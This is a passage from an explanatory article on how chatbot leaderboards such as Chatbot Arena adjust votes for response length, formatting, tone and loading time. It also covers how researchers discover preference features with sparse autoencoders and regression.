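| Q: 450 tokens, no headers | R: 150 tokens, no headers | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1 |

Maximum likelihood estimation then fits the chatbot terms and the style coefficients together, so length gets its own coefficient much as each chatbot gets a score.

A case with two chatbots and one style feature shows what the joint fit does. Suppose P and Q meet 1,000 times. In 800 comparisons P's response is longer by one unit, and P wins 488 of them. In the other 200 it is shorter by one unit, and P wins 98. The model has two unknowns, P's lead u and the length coefficient v, so it can match both results exactly:

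u + v = ln(488/312) = 0.447

u − v = ln(98/102) = −0.040

The solution is u = 0.204 and v = 0.244. Without the length column, P's lead would be ln(586/414) = 0.347, so including the column shrinks the lead by 0.143. This is close to P's average length advantage of 0.6 units times the length coefficient, 0.6 × 0.244 = 0.146. As a rule of thumb, the adjustment to a chatbot's score is the coefficient of a style feature times the chatbot's average advantage on that feature.

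### Measuring a difference in style

The entries in the style columns come from the formula

(A − B)/(A + B)

where A and B are the values for the two responses. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between short responses than between long ones, whereas AlpacaEval's formula treats the two cases alike.

The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and a response twice as long as the other gets 0.33 regardless of their lengths. It is a cruder measure for counts of headers or lists, because one header against none gives the same value, 1, as a dozen against none. If neither response has any, the formula gives 0/0, and the analyst has to set the value to zero.

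Li and colleagues then rescale the ratios. They don't explain how, but if they divide by the standard deviation, as most studies do, one unit is a typical difference between two responses rather than a doubling of length.

The version of *Does style matter?* published by LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena at the time, gives the coefficients from three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
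|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong chatbots give responses with the same formatting, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that a response one unit longer has a 56% chance of winning. After controlling for length, a one-unit lead in lists gives only a 50.8% chance, and the same lead in headers or bold text gives an even lower one.

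The Markdown features look more important when length is left out. A response that leads by one unit on all three has a predicted win rate of 55.3% in the model without length (second row) and 51.8% in the model with it (first row). As in the earlier example with length and bold text, the Markdown coefficients include much of the effect of length when length is missing. Adding the Markdown features barely changes the length coefficient.

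### Which chatbots moved

Before style control, five chatbots shared sixth place in the overall ranking because their scores were too close to separate with confidence. Afterward, they ranked between 4th and 18th.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
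| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top of the table was more stable. The newest ChatGPT model stayed first in every version of the regression, and two experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro models stayed tied for second. In the arena's hard-prompts category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th.

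Rank changes can exaggerate the size of an adjustment, because many chatbots may have similar scores. Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 before publishing them, which only changes how the scores are displayed. If a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, as in chess ratings, adjusting for length would lower the score of a chatbot whose responses are typically one unit longer than its opponents' by about 43 points.

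This also explains why Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length has the larger coefficient. Its responses were probably more unusual in how little formatting they had than in how short they were.

### What an adjusted score predicts

The gap between two chatbots' adjusted scores predicts how often one would beat the other if their responses had the same length and the same numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. In the example with P and Q, P's adjusted lead of 0.204 corresponds to a win rate of 55.1%, compared with the 58.6% of votes P won. None of the 1,000 comparisons was between responses of equal length, so the 55.1% is an interpolation that assumes the log-odds change linearly with the style difference.

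An analyst has to add the style terms back to predict real votes. An unadjusted score is better for someone who wants to know which chatbot's usual responses people will choose.

The adjusted score also doesn't predict how often P would win if its developer made its responses shorter. The shorter responses would probably leave out some of what P includes now, so P might win less than 55.1% of the time against equally long responses from Q.

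A chatbot's adjusted rank depends on which features are held equal. Claude 3 Opus would rank 14th if responses had equal length, 8th if they had equal formatting, and 10th if they had both, so it has no single style-free rank.

Li and colleagues call length a possible confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison between chatbots. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, a step on the path from the chatbot to the judge's choice, and they try to estimate the direct effect that remains when length is held equal. Mediator seems the better word, since how much a chatbot writes is part of how it behaves. An adjusted score therefore measures only one part of the chatbot's appeal, and whether readers should care only about that part is a separate question.

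Another difference is that AlpacaEval estimates a length coefficient for each chatbot, while Arena's regression has one for all of them. This makes the truncation trick much less useful in an arena, because one chatbot among many can hardly change the shared coefficient. The ratio also can't go below −1, which limits how much the regression can compensate for shortness. But if people like long responses from a chatbot that explains things well and dislike them from one that rambles, the shared coefficient will overcorrect one chatbot and undercorrect the other.

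### Tone, emoji and waiting time

Any measurable property of a response can be added to the model as another column. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the response. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic.

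| Feature | With length and formatting | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length still had the largest effect, with nearly the same coefficient as in 2024. Emoji had almost no effect, with a slightly negative coefficient. A friendly tone helped a little. The coefficients for very positive and neutral tone differ by 0.054, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.4% if the coefficients apply to the labels directly. If Chen and colleagues rescaled the labels as they did the other features, the win rate could be a few percentage points higher.

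The raw votes suggest a much larger effect, with very positive responses beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But Chen and colleagues observed that recent chatbots were more expressive than older ones, and the raw rates don't adjust for which chatbot wrote the response or how long it was. Most of the advantage over neutral responses therefore probably comes from things that accompany a cheerful tone. Chen and colleagues call the effect of positive sentiment strong, which is hard to reconcile with their coefficients.

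In one exception to the general pattern, very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time in the raw results. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferred chatbots that delivered it. A single coefficient for each tone averages over these requests and all others.

When the regression included all ten features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Length probably explains much of this change, since its coefficient is more than five times the size of any tone coefficient.

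Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes an arena built into an ordinary chat application. While a user is talking to one chatbot, the application sometimes offers a comparison between that chatbot's next response and a rival's. Users may tend to favor the chatbot they are already using, so the regression includes an indicator for it, as well as an intercept. The style features are the differences between the two responses in token count, Markdown elements and loading time.

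Length was again a strong predictor. Responses on the left won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response, and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to choose the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern.

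The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of six of the 13 chatbots.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
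| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini chatbots wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the length adjustment. Adjusting for loading time hurt chatbots that reason at length before they answer, such as the extended-thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1. This adjustment is the least convincing of the three. If taking longer helps a chatbot give a better answer, the loading-time coefficient will include some of the value of that better answer, and the adjustment will remove it from the chatbot's score.

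The Markdown adjustment is better justified for o3, because the interface Scale AI used to access it didn't consistently return formatted text, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. Adjusting for Markdown alone compensated for this problem and raised o3 from 9th to 5th.

### Reasons and reservations

To argue for adjusting the rankings, Li and colleagues imagine two chatbots. One is accurate but terse, and the other is less accurate but writes long, attractively formatted responses. A single score combines accuracy and style, so a reader can't tell which chatbot is more often correct. They accept that style is part of what people want, and they present the adjusted ranking alongside the original.

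Dubois and colleagues are more concerned with incentives. A judge's preference for long responses may do little harm while those responses also tend to be good. Once developers start lengthening responses to win, length becomes a worse guide to quality, and the leaderboard rewards padding. Scale AI aims to measure chatbots' underlying capabilities separately from their presentation.

Li and colleagues note that their data are observational and that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. In their example, a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the response longer and may also make the answer better. The length coefficient then includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so adjusting for length may remove quality along with bias. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials of length and formatting to separate quality from bias. Chen and colleagues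 have the same reservation about tone, because positive responses may also be better in other ways.

Dubois and colleagues tested their method on only one benchmark, with fairly simple English instructions and a single prompt for the judge. They also call comparing answers at equal length a simplifying assumption about what people want to know. Someone choosing a chatbot for quick factual questions may prefer short responses, but brevity doesn't raise a score that removes the effect of length.

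### Arena's current settings

By 2026, style control was a routine part of Arena's leaderboards. The full leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026 has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video. Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because features are easy to add to it, according to its *FAQ*. The company has also published the code, so outsiders can apply style control to the votes it releases.

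According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there. This exception suggests that style-adjusted scores were the default elsewhere, including for ordinary chat. It also shows that a length coefficient estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

The style features are probably still the four from 2024. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged every change to its method since July 2025, and the log contains no changes to these features through late October 2026. Chen and colleagues had planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but that extension isn't in the log.

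Arena has, however, added two features unrelated to style, which correct for biases in a new kind of vote. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen chatbots, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. In these votes, users favored the response on the left, although position had made almost no difference in earlier Arena votes. They also favored chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier part of the conversation.

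Arena added a column for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents. The second column marks a response whose chatbot comes from the same company as the chatbot in the earlier turns, and the regression removes the resulting advantage from the chatbot's score. Removing this advantage is easier to justify than removing the effect of length, because the advantage depends on which chatbot the user happened to be talking to before the battle began.

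## Finding the features automatically

The regressions so far used features that researchers had listed in advance, so they can't estimate the effect of a property that nobody measured. If people vote against refusals, for example, a regression without a refusal feature may attribute the effect to length and formatting, because refusals tend to be short and plain. If the missing property is unrelated to everything on the list, its effect will look like noise. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to derive the features from the responses.

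### From pairs of responses to named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete method. The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two responses differ, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

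To find meaningful patterns in them, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable patterns. With e for the difference between the embeddings,

z = the largest entries of W·e + b, with the rest set to zero

ê = V·z + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the rebuilt difference ê as close as possible to e, without using people's choices. The list z holds 32 feature values, and only about four are nonzero for each pair. Because so few features have to describe each pair, each feature tends to capture one recognizable kind of difference. A positive value means that response A has more of the property, and a negative value means that response B does.

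To name each feature, GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of that feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits each description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description for which GPT-5 mini's judgments correlate best with the feature's values, and they discard the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, they keep 19.6 of the 32 features, compared with 4.9 when they use principal components, a standard way to summarize variation in data.

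The last step is a logistic regression for each surviving feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of that one feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations. Length is the only control, so the regression does not adjust for which chatbot wrote each answer.

### Prediction compared with a reward model

To see how much the features capture together, Movva and colleagues put them all into one regression and compared it with a reward model (also called a preference model) trained on the same choices. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked comparison that A won gets a higher predicted probability of A winning than a randomly picked one that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

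| Dataset | Discovered features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The discovered features predicted poorly on HH-RLHF. Their AUC of 0.587 corresponds to predicting roughly 56% of choices correctly, while the preset labels of Sharma and colleagues predicted 71.3% in the helpfulness part of the same dataset. The two studies selected different comparisons, but the choices were probably about equally predictable, because the reward models in both were right about 72% of the time (converting the AUC of 0.789 in the same way). A preset list can evidently predict better than a discovered one, but discovery can find properties nobody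 thought to list.

One reason for the gap may be that GPT-4 read the prompt when it labeled pairs for the 2023 study, whereas the autoencoder uses only the responses. The autoencoder can also find only features that the embeddings capture, and embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

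### What a dataset can measure and what people express

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features on which paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people choose. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, the votes can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones.

A regression can measure a preference for a feature only if the two responses differ on it in enough pairs. With 10,000 comparisons, the coefficient of a feature coded −1, 0 or +1 has a standard error of about 0.05 if the responses differ on it in 16% of pairs. If they differ in only 1%, the standard error is 0.2, and even a large effect could go unnoticed. In the Arena data, only 1% of pairs differed in whether the responses ignored an instruction to answer in a single word, so a preference about this would be hard to detect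 even if people have one.

Which features vary depends on how researchers generate the responses. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 chatbots and differ mainly in tone, style and whether they engage with the topic. Community Alignment's designers prompted one chatbot for four responses with diverse values. Those responses differ in content, such as whether they emphasize tradition, luxury or the environment. Finding and naming the features doesn't require votes, so researchers can check what varies before paying for any.

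The autoencoder tends to learn features that vary a lot, since those help most in reconstructing the differences. A single wrong number in a long answer barely changes the embedding, so it is unlikely to become a feature even if it decides the vote.

### Seven datasets with conflicting preferences

For each feature, Movva and colleagues report the win rate of the response with more of the feature minus the win rate of its rival, with length held constant. A gap of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins 34.5% of the time and its rival wins 65.5%. The last column of the table lists the converted figures.

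| Dataset | Feature | Pairs that differ | Gap in points | Win rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 | 34.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting | 45% | +19 | 59.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | 11% | +14 | 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | 27% | −34 | 33% |
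| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 | 54.5% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | +7 | 53.5% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | 13% | −34 | 33% |
| Tulu 3 | Short, minimal response | 42% | −34 | 33% |

(A formula in the paper's appendix would instead measure the change from an even match. For responses in Community Alignment that use prose instead of lists, which have a gap of −48 points, that would mean a win rate of 2%. The coefficient for prose is −0.37 per standard deviation, averaged across annotators with differing tastes. Prose differs in 16% of pairs, so a typical difference is 1/√0.16 = 2.5 standard deviations, and σ(−0.37 × 2.5) is 28%. This fits the conversion in the table, which gives 26%.)

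Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features with similar names may differ slightly between datasets. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Arena voters strongly favored an informal tone, but a dislike of informality in PRISM was the largest effect of all. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and a single coefficient fitted to the mixture could be close to zero even though every group of voters cared about the feature.

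The sustainability result shows how easily a coefficient can mislead. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. For example, a user who asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event got one response about tuxedos and another about renting clothes to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability even where it matters.

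### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the Arena votes against refusals affect training. They selected the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, in which one response typically declined a toxic request and the other complied. They reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, rose 37 percentage points, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark didn't change significantly.

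The experiment shows that the feature identifies votes that strongly influence what a reward model learns. It doesn't confirm the size of the coefficient, because the relabeling used the feature's values and not its coefficient. It also doesn't show why people voted as they did, since a reward model can learn an association whatever its cause. The coefficient covers all refusals, including any unjustified ones, while the 1,000 pairs are the clearest cases.

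Reversing the same votes also changed the Arena ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and the scores of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Style control would instead add a column for refusals and compare chatbots as if they refused equally often. Reversing votes goes further because it counts the refusal as the better response.

### Features proposed in words

A language model can also propose features without embeddings. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired responses and suggest ways in which two chatbots differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two cheaper language models then scored each pair −1, 0 or +1 on every suggestion, reading the pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second response. The researchers dropped suggestions on which the two models rarely agreed or which didn't distinguish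 the chatbots. They then asked for new suggestions based on the pairs that the remaining features misclassified, and used logistic regression to predict the votes.

They applied this to Arena battles between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Using the ten best features, they could identify which chatbot wrote a response 80% of the time, compared with 72% using a preset list of ten. With either list, they could predict only about 61% of votes, which is unsurprising because the search is for features that separate the chatbots, whether or not voters care about them. The features helped explain Llama's popularity. It used more humor and formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to favor all three.

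*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) also starts from proposals in words, but it produces a short list of rules that a language model applies to new pairs. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the human choices in a dataset, derived rules from 324 pairs and tested them on another 324. A language model agreed with 61% of the reversed choices with the rules and 34% without them, so the rules conveyed preferences quite unlike its own.

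Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method, taking ten features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in one regression, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method found something the other missed. The rules from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be broad, such as answering the question with specifics, and none captured the Arena votes against refusals.

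### Reward models and readable features

Unlike the regressions so far, a reward model learns its own features. Let h be the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a prompt and a response. The reward is a weighted sum, r = w·h, and

P(A preferred) = σ(rA − rB) = σ(w·(hA − hB))

This is still a Bradley-Terry model with features, and training maximizes the same likelihood. But training also changes the network that computes h, so the log-likelihood is no longer concave and may have many peaks. The individual weights have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix M, replacing h with M·h and w with (Mᵀ)⁻¹·w leaves every reward unchanged.

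Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, measured the trade-off between prediction and readability. They used choices made by three language models acting as judges, and extracted 32 features with each of five methods.

| Source of the 32 features | Features with a verified name | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
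| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| The 32 most predictive of 128 autoencoder features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Principal components of a network trained on the choices | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained on the choices | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

Features from networks trained on people's choices predicted preferences far better, but Wedgwood and colleagues could name few of these features. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which only these networks used.

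In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the internal activity of a language model as it processed ordinary text, then froze the part that computes the features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for any response. A feature for harmful advice got a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming got +0.00080.

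This reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional one with nearly twice as many parameters. It scored 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the trained autoencoder, so the autoencoder's features helped. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight on a safety feature, rewards rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere.

The weights are still hard to interpret as coefficients. Zhang and colleagues continued to train the language model's lower layers on people's choices, so those choices helped shape the features. They also fitted about 65,000 weights to roughly 80,000 comparisons, too few to estimate each weight reliably.

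### Features that change between runs

Autoencoders trained on the same data can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting weights of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, and found that just 30% of the features recurred. They conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the data, but not the only one.

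Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features stable across runs carried most of the information needed for prediction. The unstable features reflected patterns that recurred as a group, but each run split them into different features.

That is more reassuring for predictions than for coefficients. Suppose one run finds two features with coefficients of 0.30 and 0, and another finds the same two dimensions rotated by 45 degrees, which makes both coefficients 0.21. The two models make identical predictions, but only one feature matters in the first model, while both matter equally in the second.

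The problem may be smaller with only 32 features. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and found that features from one generally had close counterparts in the other. For example, both had a feature for asking clarifying questions. They matched each feature to its nearest neighbor, but published only five of the matches and no overall rate of agreement. Researchers also have to choose the number of features. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features produced 24 that were distinct and named, while an autoencoder with 128 produced 72. Across the seven datasets, the larger lists didn't predict choices any better.

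### Names that fit poorly

A coefficient belongs to the feature's numerical values, and the name may describe them badly. With 300 test pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough for a name to pass. The average correlation was 0.33, which means that a typical name accounts for about a tenth of the variation in its feature. (The verdicts have only three possible values, so even a perfect name would fall short of 1.)

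Three outside researchers rated all 47 features they reviewed as clear, but they judged only the wording, not its fit to the data. Better evidence comes from annotators in Community Alignment who explained their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

An analyst can estimate the named property's coefficient by having a person or a language model label new pairs using only the name, and then running the regression on those labels. Movva and colleagues did this when they compared datasets. The method avoids relying on the autoencoder's values, but errors in the labels can still bias the estimate.

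### Choosing features and estimating coefficients on the same votes

An analyst who uses the same votes to choose features and estimate their coefficients will exaggerate the coefficients. Even if none of 32 independent features had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would give an 81% chance of finding at least one significant. Movva and colleagues apply a stricter threshold to prevent such false discoveries, but it doesn't correct the size of the estimates that pass.

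Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.02. To pass the significance threshold corrected for 32 features, the estimate must be at least 0.063. About a quarter of estimates would pass, and those would average 0.075, which is 50% above the true value.

Movva and colleagues avoid part of this problem because the choices don't affect which features the autoencoder finds. But they selected features for the outside researchers by taking the ten with the largest coefficients in each of five datasets, and then refitted the model. If they used the same votes for both steps, it is unsurprising that 47 of the 50 remained significant. The problem is more direct in Wedgwood and colleagues' version that keeps the 32 most predictive of 128 features.

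The usual remedy is to choose features with one half of the votes and estimate their coefficients with the other. This raises the standard errors by about 41%, but the chance patterns that got a feature chosen no longer inflate its coefficient. The autoencoder can still train on every pair, because it doesn't use the votes. If the data identify voters, each person's votes should stay in the same half, so that one person's tastes can't influence both the choice of features and the estimates.

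## Separating features that occur together, and what their coefficients mean

Splitting the votes stops chance patterns from inflating a coefficient, but it doesn't separate features that usually occur together. Long responses tend to have more bold text, more lists and more content, so the coefficient for any one of these depends on which of the others are in the model. Even a stable coefficient could reflect a bias, a sensible preference, or something else that decided the vote.

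### Bold text in a French arena

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,113 French-language comparisons from it, covering 116 chatbots. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text the voter had seen before voting.

Besides formatting and answer length, the measured features were readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. The usual measure of variety, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. The moving-average version, MATTR, averages this ratio over a sliding 50-word window, so it hardly depends on the text's length.

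The table shows how the odds of winning change when a response scores one standard deviation higher than the other response on a feature. Every column comes from models that include chatbot terms.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
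| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses only 127,092 comparisons because some responses lacked a language measure. On those same comparisons, the figure for bold with other formatting is +20.4%, so the fall to +11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample.

The +27.0% figure for bold predicts how well a response with more bold text does, including the help it gets from whatever usually accompanies bold. The +11.0% figure applies to responses that match on the other twelve features in the full model. The combined effect of features that occur together is more stable across models than their separate effects. In the formatting model, leading by one standard deviation on all five kinds of formatting multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by 1.44. In the full model, leading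 on all five and on length multiplies them by 1.38.

Some coefficients in the full model make little sense alone. The type-token ratio has a coefficient equivalent to −26.3%, which seems to mean that people dislike varied vocabulary, but the coefficient for MATTR has the opposite sign. This is probably because the type-token ratio partly measures length. That overlap also affects the length coefficient, which shrank when the language features were added to the model. The +8.3% for length describes an unusual kind of long response, one that uses proportionally more different words and so keeps the same type-token ratio as a shorter response.

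Leaving out the chatbot terms changes the estimates even more. Without them, the full model gives +29.1% for bold, +32.3% for MATTR and +23.7% for average sentence length. With them, the estimate for sentence length falls to +2.3%, so most of its apparent effect came from people preferring the chatbots that write longer sentences.

The coefficient for MATTR was still +13.3% when Zilinskas and colleagues excluded capitalized words, a rough way to remove names, and +11.7% when they excluded common function words such as articles. They avoid calling MATTR a measure of vocabulary richness because technical terms also raise it. Repetitive padding would lower MATTR, so the coefficient might reflect a dislike of repetition.

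They also tested whether features work in combination, for example whether bold text matters more in a response that has headers. They multiplied the feature differences in pairs and added all ten products to the formatting model. None was significant after a correction for multiple tests, but these products can't detect such a pattern. If response A has both features and response B has neither, the product of the differences is 1 × 1 = 1. If B has both and A has neither, it is −1 × −1 = 1. The term therefore shifts the prediction toward the same side in both cases. Since each side wins about half the time, its coefficient should be near zero even if voters prefer the combination. A suitable term would multiply the features within each response and then subtract the products: (bold × headers in A) − (bold × headers in B).

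### Short responses and long conversations

The length coefficient also depends on how long the responses are. In comparisons of shorter responses, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of being preferred by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% for longer responses. Part of this difference may arise because the study measured length gaps in raw tokens, and the same gap matters more between short responses.

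In another 11% of comparisons, the user had sent at least two messages before voting. Bold text mattered much less in these conversations. In the full model, its coefficient was +15.8% after a single message and +3.1% after two or more. The coefficient for headers fell from +8.6% to +3.5%. The changes for length (+10.9% to +7.7%) and MATTR (+16.2% to +13.7%) were not significant.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting works as a cue, which matters most when voters have little other information. After several messages, voters have also seen how each chatbot handles corrections and remembers what they said. But voters choose whether to continue, so the people and tasks in long conversations may differ from those in short ones.

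The bold coefficient may also have shrunk because the study counts formatting across all of a chatbot's messages so far. Five extra bold phrases are a large difference in one short response but a small one across four, so the coefficient could shrink even if voters' tastes stayed the same. The coefficient for MATTR, which doesn't accumulate across messages, changed little, which fits this explanation. But the coefficient for length, which does accumulate, fell much less than the one for bold, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

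### Words, pages and charts in data reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies longer and more varied responses. Users upload a dataset with a request, and two chatbots working as agents each write code and produce a report. The reports average 13 pages and take about 12 minutes. The study covers 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 chatbots.

For each of nine features, Sun and colleagues calculated the difference between the logarithms of its values in the two reports and expressed it in standard deviations. They then fitted models with each feature alone and with all nine together, including chatbot terms in every model.

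| Feature | Win rate of the report with more | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio jointly (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Steps taken by the chatbot | 62.4% | 1.51 | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
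| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 | 0.94 (0.66–1.32) |

The odds ratio for words falls from 1.28 when words are the only feature to 0.81 in the joint model. This isn't evidence that people dislike words, because the interval includes 1 and the standard error is nearly three times as large as in the words-only model. The joint estimate also describes an unusual report, one with more words but the same number of pages, figures, tables and tokens, which would make it dense. For a report that leads by one standard deviation on each of words, pages, figures and tables, the four joint coefficients add up to 0.45, a predicted win rate of 61%.

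The coefficient for figures instead rises, from 1.51 when figures are the only feature to 1.68 in the joint model. Reports with more figures probably also have more words and pages, which have negative estimates in the joint model, so the figures-only coefficient includes some of that penalty.

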